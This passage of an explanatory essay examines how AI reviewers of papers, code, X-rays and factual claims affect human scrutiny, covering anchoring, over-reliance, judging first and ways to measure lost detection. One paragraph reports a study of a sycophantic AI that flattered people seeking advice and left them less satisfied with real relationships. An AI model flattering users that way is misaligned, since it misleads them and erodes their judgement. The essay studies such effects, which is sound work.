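The published results don't show whether authors became more confident in their papers, and it isn't obvious that they should have. An author who has repaired a serious gap in a proof has good reason to trust that step more, but because she overlooked the gap at first, she may also have reason to trust the other steps less.

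AI criticism can also lower people's confidence. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) describes novice counsellors who practised on simulated patients and received AI feedback on their replies. One who got suggestions on six of seven replies said "everything was challenged". Another preferred the AI's alternatives to her own replies and began to doubt herself. An AI reviewer that lists many problems might similarly lower an author's confidence, at least until she fixes them.

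### Do authors revise more?

A randomised experiment found that AI feedback made authors slightly more confident. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covered 31,020 preprints posted in early 2024. The researchers chose half the preprints at random, emailed AI feedback to their authors, and sent nothing to the other authors. Over the next month, authors who got the feedback posted 12.55% more revised versions than those who did not.

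In absolute terms, this is an increase of 0.005 revisions per paper, from about 0.04, or one extra revision for every 200 papers that received feedback. The authors hadn't asked for the feedback, it arrived one to five months after they posted the paper, and some probably never opened it. The effect on authors who ask for an AI review just before submitting could be much larger.

The email might also have worked simply by reminding people of their papers, since the control group received no email. Wang and colleagues argue against this because the extra revisions seemed to change substance more than wording, but they describe that analysis as exploratory. They didn't measure whether the papers got better.

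Revisions rose by about 20% for teams with less-cited researchers and by about 19% for teams at an earlier career stage, with no detectable change for more established teams. Established authors may already get plenty of comments from colleagues, or may be more confident that they don't need the AI's.

Authors' stated intentions are a poor guide to their behaviour. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an earlier tool that gave authors AI feedback. More than 70% of those who answered a survey after using it found it useful, and a similar share said they intended to revise. Those authors had chosen to use the tool, so their answers aren't directly comparable with the behaviour of people who received an unexpected email, but the difference between the stated intentions and that behaviour is very large.

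### Do authors check less themselves?

No experiment seems to test whether authors check their own work less because an AI will review it. Some participants in the survey by Lee and colleagues described something close to this. One said that spelling and grammar help from AI gave her reassurance "without having to bother another person to check it for me". Another used to have colleagues check his writing in several rounds and now compares alternative versions from an AI. For these two, AI replaced colleagues' checks more than their own. A third, who wrote marketing material with ChatGPT, left verification to another part of the team.

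Reviewers have complained of programmers who no longer read the code they submit. But an AI wrote that code, and the programmers may have skipped reading it whether or not another AI was going to review it. How carefully people check also depends on the stakes. A pharmacist told Lee and colleagues that she double-checked a professional document she had written with ChatGPT because an error could lead to her suspension.

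Authors may also check less if they don't expect to take the blame. LeadDev asked its survey respondents who is accountable when one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Only 48% named the person who had requested the change, and 14% named the person who had approved it.

A company could test this by telling a random half of its programmers that an AI will review their next change before a colleague does, then counting the faults in what each group submits. If the group expecting an AI review submitted more faults, they were probably checking their own work less. The AI would have to stay off until everyone had submitted, or it would remove faults before the company could count them.

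### Do authors resist human objections?

An author who has passed an AI check can reasonably be more confident. If she thinks there is a chance *p* that her proof has a serious gap, and an AI that finds a share *a* of such gaps and never raises false alarms reports none, the chance falls to

*p*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *pa*).

With *p* = 30% and *a* = 60%, the chance of a gap falls to about 15%. Suppose she runs the AI three times and it finds nothing each time. If she treats these as three independent checks, she will put the chance of a gap below 3%. But if the AI misses the same gaps every time, the last two runs add no information and the chance is still 15%.

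A referee then says that the proof has a gap. Suppose referees say this eight times as often about proofs with a gap as about sound ones. If the author had put the chance of a gap at 15%, she should now put it at about 58% and think the referee is probably right. If she had put it below 3%, she will raise it only to about 18% and probably conclude that the referee has misunderstood. She could dismiss a correct objection without being stubborn, just because she had counted the AI's approval three times.

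No experiment seems to have tested whether this happens, and the closest research studied a quite different situation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 people who sought personal advice from an AI that tended to flatter them. After three weeks, these users were less satisfied with their real social interactions and almost as likely to turn to the AI for advice as to close friends and family. An author who is used to an encouraging AI might similarly find a blunt referee harder to listen to. But an AI reviewer that lists faults doesn't flatter the author, and accepting a criticism of a proof is very different from taking advice about one's life.

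People can also resist criticism when no AI has approved their work. Some reviewers who spoke to Chen and colleagues ignored an AI's comments on their finished reviews, and one explained that he was confident in what he had written.

AI might make human criticism easier to accept. In an experiment in *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025), people received critical feedback on their writing, and some also received a positive summary written by an AI. Both groups became less confident in their writing, but those who received the summary felt more capable of revising it.

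## Which ways of arranging the review preserve human scrutiny?

The most obvious remedy is to have the reviewer judge the work before she opens the AI's review, because she can't rely on a list of faults she hasn't seen. Other remedies are to make her wait, show her evidence without a verdict, or have an AI argue with her. All of these can backfire, because the AI is often right and people who rely on it less may also reject some of its good advice.

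### Judging first, then seeing the AI's view

Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two ways of arranging the review with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

Radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start reported 71% of flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who judged first and saw the flags afterwards. The AI flagged only findings it rated at least 60% likely, so comparing findings close to that threshold helps separate the flag's effect from differences between the findings. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 48% of findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below, a gap of 28 points. For those who judged first,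 the gap was 15 points (40% and 25%). They hardly changed their answers after seeing the flags, so their gap mostly reflects real differences between the findings. The extra 13 points in the other group are a rough estimate of the flag's effect.

Judging first made less difference to whether radiologists caught findings the AI had missed. Among the findings that experts disagree about least, radiologists who saw the AI's view from the start caught 73% of those it had missed, and those who judged first caught 75%. The margins of error are wide enough that there could still be a real difference. The form also listed all 33 findings, so neither group could easily forget to look for one. Code reviewers have no such list, so judging first might help them more.

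The cost was that the radiologists who judged first then largely ignored the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. Yet the AI was usually right in these disagreements, as the published averages show. The AI was right on 94% of findings and this group on 90%, and their final answers differed on 11%. If *x* is the percentage of findings on which only the AI was right and *y* the percentage on which only the radiologist was, then

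*x* + *y* = 11 and *x* − *y* = 4,

so *x* is 7.5, and the AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements. "Right" here means agreeing with at least half of the experts who had labelled the X-ray.

Most reviewers at ICLR 2025 who received AI comments on a finished review also left it unchanged. Fogliato and colleagues see promise in adjusting the other arrangement, where people see the AI's view from the start. To reduce anchoring, they suggest asking radiologists for written reasons when they reject a high-confidence AI result on a critical finding. Written answers might also help people who judge first. For example, a code reviewer could finish her own search and then answer each serious AI comment in writing. The radiology experiment tested neither idea, and requiring written answers from people who judge first would add work to an arrangement that participants already found less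 helpful. Radiologists who judged first called the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% for those who saw its view from the start, although both groups spent about the same time per image.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several ways of slowing people down. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

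| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to decide, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The AI's mistakes resemble those of a reviewer who misses the main fault and reports a minor one. Seeing the AI's suggestion immediately cut people's success from 49% to 8% on the meals where the AI was wrong, and slowing people down recovered a little under half of that loss.

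But overall accuracy rose by only one point. Doing 19 points better on a quarter of the meals should have raised it by nearly five, so people must have done worse when the AI was right, scoring roughly 67% instead of 72%. On these figures, slowing people down improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. Slowing them down could still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if missing a serious fault does much more harm than rejecting a good suggestion.

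The three methods did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a full independent judgement to a short wait. A full judgement may be better for a long paper, where 30 seconds isn't enough to form an opinion.

Participants found the slower versions more complex. They did not like them significantly less on average, but the half who most enjoyed demanding thinking liked them significantly less, even though this half benefited more. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do better with the versions they liked and trusted less. Many reviewers would probably switch off a delay like this if their company let them.

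A milder option is to show only part of the AI's explanation and let people work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that this reduced over-reliance in two experiments, including one where 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Self-check lists are milder still, but they had no added benefit for students who also had an AI's prompts.

### Evidence in place of a verdict

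In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They built an assistant that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 72 people. Their main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was low and its verdict was right only about 60% of the time.

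Accuracy clearly improved overall only when people saw the search results and quotations without the assistant's reasoning and verdict. These people were right 79% of the time when the hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71% for people without help, and 64% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 62% without help. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was correct, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong.

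Evidence may help preserve scrutiny because it lets people skip the AI's opinion. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a trial run of a fact-checking experiment in which people often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanations. The study was about reactions to the AI, so the researchers changed the task to prevent this. An organisation that wants independent judgement might prefer the original task.

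An AI could show a code reviewer a failing test, or a list of the other places that use a changed function, and let her decide whether it matters. But fact-checkers already know which sentence to check, whereas a code reviewer has to notice the fault first. If the AI's review doesn't cover what happens when two people edit the same record, it won't show her any evidence about it. Showing evidence may therefore help people judge the AI's points without helping them look for problems it didn't raise.

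The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of checkers, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75% to 83%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy. An arrangement that helps new reviewers may therefore not help experienced ones, or may even make them less accurate.

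In one experiment, people who had practised by seeing evidence before the AI's answer showed no detectable advantage when they later checked claims without AI. The experiment, reported in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), had 552 American adults practise on ten health claims. One group saw the AI's answer first, another saw evidence and had to make an initial judgement before seeing the answer, and a third practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of the participants judged 16 new claims with evidence but no AI answer.

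That doesn't show that the order made no difference, because the test for whether the two AI groups were equivalent to within five percentage points was also inconclusive. The AI was always correct during practice, so people had no chance to learn to catch its mistakes. The result doesn't contradict Jain and colleagues' finding, because they measured how well people did while they had the evidence, not what they learned from it.

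Jain and colleagues also tried having people check only the sentences the AI was unsure about and accepting its verdict on the rest. When the checkers were given evidence to help them, this method was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The gain was much smaller in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), where combining an AI's judgements with those of more than 420 people raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over the AI alone. This was because people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items. Sorting by confidence also suits verdicts better than reviews, because an AI may be quite confident about code that contains a fault it hasn't noticed.

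### An AI that argues the other side

An AI could also challenge the first AI's conclusions, so that people have to defend them. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 120 small groups who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Each member made a prediction alone, saw an AI's prediction and then discussed the case with the others. In some groups, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate against either the AI or the majority of the group. It either asked a few questions at the start or took part throughout.

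Only the chatbot that argued against the AI throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy, and only just (*p* = 0.047, in one of four comparisons with the control group). It did not significantly reduce how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong. The improvement came mostly from the types of defendant that the AI had been trained on. Accuracy did not reliably improve for Black defendants with relatively few earlier offences, whom the researchers had left out of the AI's training data. This is disappointing, because the chatbot was meant to help people notice the AI's blind spots. However, the chatbot used GPT-3.5, an old model, and the researchers hadn't told it about the gap in the training data.

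These groups talked more than groups without a chatbot. They were also the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance the lowest and found their teammates' information less useful. Some groups learned to ignore a chatbot that repeated itself, and one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". A team that saw the same objections on every pull request would probably tire of them too. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) recommends considering when such a chatbot speaks and how engaged the group is, since badly timed challenges could harm the discussion.

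Showing people AI arguments on both sides doesn't necessarily help. In one of the fact-checking conditions, Jain and colleagues gave people one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. These people did about as well as those without help, whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored the arguments.

### Upfront or on request?

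The ten developers in the WirelessCar trial generally preferred to start from an AI review, although this seems more likely than asking the AI questions to narrow their search. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* describes the on-request tool, which was designed partly in response to the GPT-4 experiment so that developers would examine all the code without the AI pointing them to particular lines.

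Developers liked the upfront review most for large or unfamiliar changes. One thought it would help most in teams where people usually skim the code and say it looks good. That is plausible, because people who skim would find few problems on their own, so the AI's review can't reduce their scrutiny much. But another developer worried about getting "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. Some developers preferred to ask questions as they went along when they knew the code well, and they may also be the people whose independent search is most valuable.

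Developers' preferences can therefore conflict with scrutiny, but it isn't clear how much they did here because nobody counted the faults each developer found. The meal experiment provides some support for offering help on request, since making people click to see the AI's suggestion was one of the methods that reduced over-reliance. In ordinary work, though, a busy reviewer might click as soon as the page opens.

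One WirelessCar developer proposed a compromise in which the AI explains what the code does, the reviewer looks for problems, and only afterwards she asks the AI whether there are any more. She would get help with unfamiliar code before seeing the AI's list of faults. The explanation can still mislead her if it describes what the code is meant to do rather than what it does.

### How could an organisation measure the effect?

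None of these experiments shows what a particular team's reviewers miss in their ordinary work. In *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) plan a randomised trial with 50 students to test whether AI feedback that indicates its own reliability helps students find major problems without anchoring their judgement. An organisation can also test its own reviewers, using faults that its AI reviewer misses.

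Suppose a company takes 250 bugs from its own history and puts each one back into a suitable code change. Its AI reviewer finds 150 and misses 100. Two people then separately review each change with a missed bug, and only one of them, chosen at random, sees the AI's review. The company keeps a copy of that review. Both people should see the same version of the code, because if authors fixed the AI's findings for only one reviewer, that reviewer would have cleaner code to read. Somebody also has to keep a list of the seeded bugs and make sure that none reaches users.

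Reviewers who don't see the AI's review find 45 of the 100 missed bugs, and those who do find 30. The residual detection rate is therefore 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 39%. The AI's review seems to have cost 15 percentage points of detection. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.30 × 0.70/100) ≈ 0.068,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2 points to a loss of about 28. The company can be fairly confident that its reviewers find fewer of these bugs when they see the AI's review, but the loss could be trivial or very serious. If the true loss were 15 points, a test of this size would detect it only about 60% of the time.

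Even that is optimistic if only a few people do the reviews, because a careless reviewer will miss several bugs. If ten people in each group review ten bugs each, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 100 bugs provide only about as much information as 53 independent ones. The interval then runs from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 33. Having 50 reviewers check two bugs each is better than having ten check ten each.

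To find out whether the review as a whole got worse, the company also needs to know how many of the other 150 bugs people find without the AI. Suppose they find 55%. Without the AI, reviewers then find

0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 45% = 51%

of all the bugs. With it, if authors fix everything the AI correctly reports, the total is

60% + 0.4 × 30% = 72%.

If the residual detection rate were only 21%, the bottom of its confidence interval, the total would still be about 68%. The company could therefore be fairly sure that the AI had improved its reviews, even though it had only a rough idea of how much human scrutiny it had lost. This assumes the AI finds new bugs as easily as old ones, which it might not if its training data included the old fixes.

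### Measuring again after six months

If the company has been switching the AI on for a random half of pull requests, repeating the test later won't show the difference between a team that always has the AI and one that never does. By then, every reviewer will be used to working with the AI, even when reviewing without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) show in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that randomising case by case gives biased results when people change with exposure to the algorithm. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed took such changes into account.

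They recommend randomly assigning people instead, so that some always have the AI, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. After six months, the company could compare four groups on a new set of bugs that the AI misses. The detection rates here are invented.

| Group | AI review shown in the test? | Missed bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI | No | 45% |
| Seeing it for the first time | Yes | 30% |
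| Had it for six months | Yes | 20% |
| Had it for six months, now without it | No | 40% |

The total loss of 25 points includes an immediate loss of 15 (from 45% to 30%) and a further 10 from habituation (from 30% to 20%). People who lose the AI after six months do 5 points worse than those who never had it, which may reflect declining skill.

These losses call for different responses. If most of the loss is immediate, the company should change what reviewers see or when they see it. If the loss grows over time, Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular training, or showing the AI's output only in cases where it is most likely to help. If reviewers do worse once the AI is gone, they may need regular practice without it.

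With 100 bugs per group, the company could detect the total loss of 25 points but probably not the 10 points from habituation. Detecting the habituation loss reliably would take about 300 bugs per group, and detecting the 5-point drop in unaided performance would take nearly 1,600. Few companies could manage that alone, though several could pool their results. A small company might do better with only two groups, one that always has the AI and one that never does. It would learn the total loss more precisely, but not how much of it came from habituation.

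Trattner recommends deciding in advance how small a difference would count as no difference, because a small test can miss a real loss. Colleagues also pick up each other's habits, so it may be better to randomise whole teams rather than individuals. Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes that the AI stays the same throughout. If the company upgrades the AI, it will have to find a new set of bugs that the upgraded AI misses, and these may be harder for people to find too. The results from the group without the AI would show whether they are.

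Reviewers who know that some changes contain seeded bugs may also read more carefully. The results would then be a poor guide to review on teams that don't seed bugs, but the company might want to keep seeding them to encourage careful reading.
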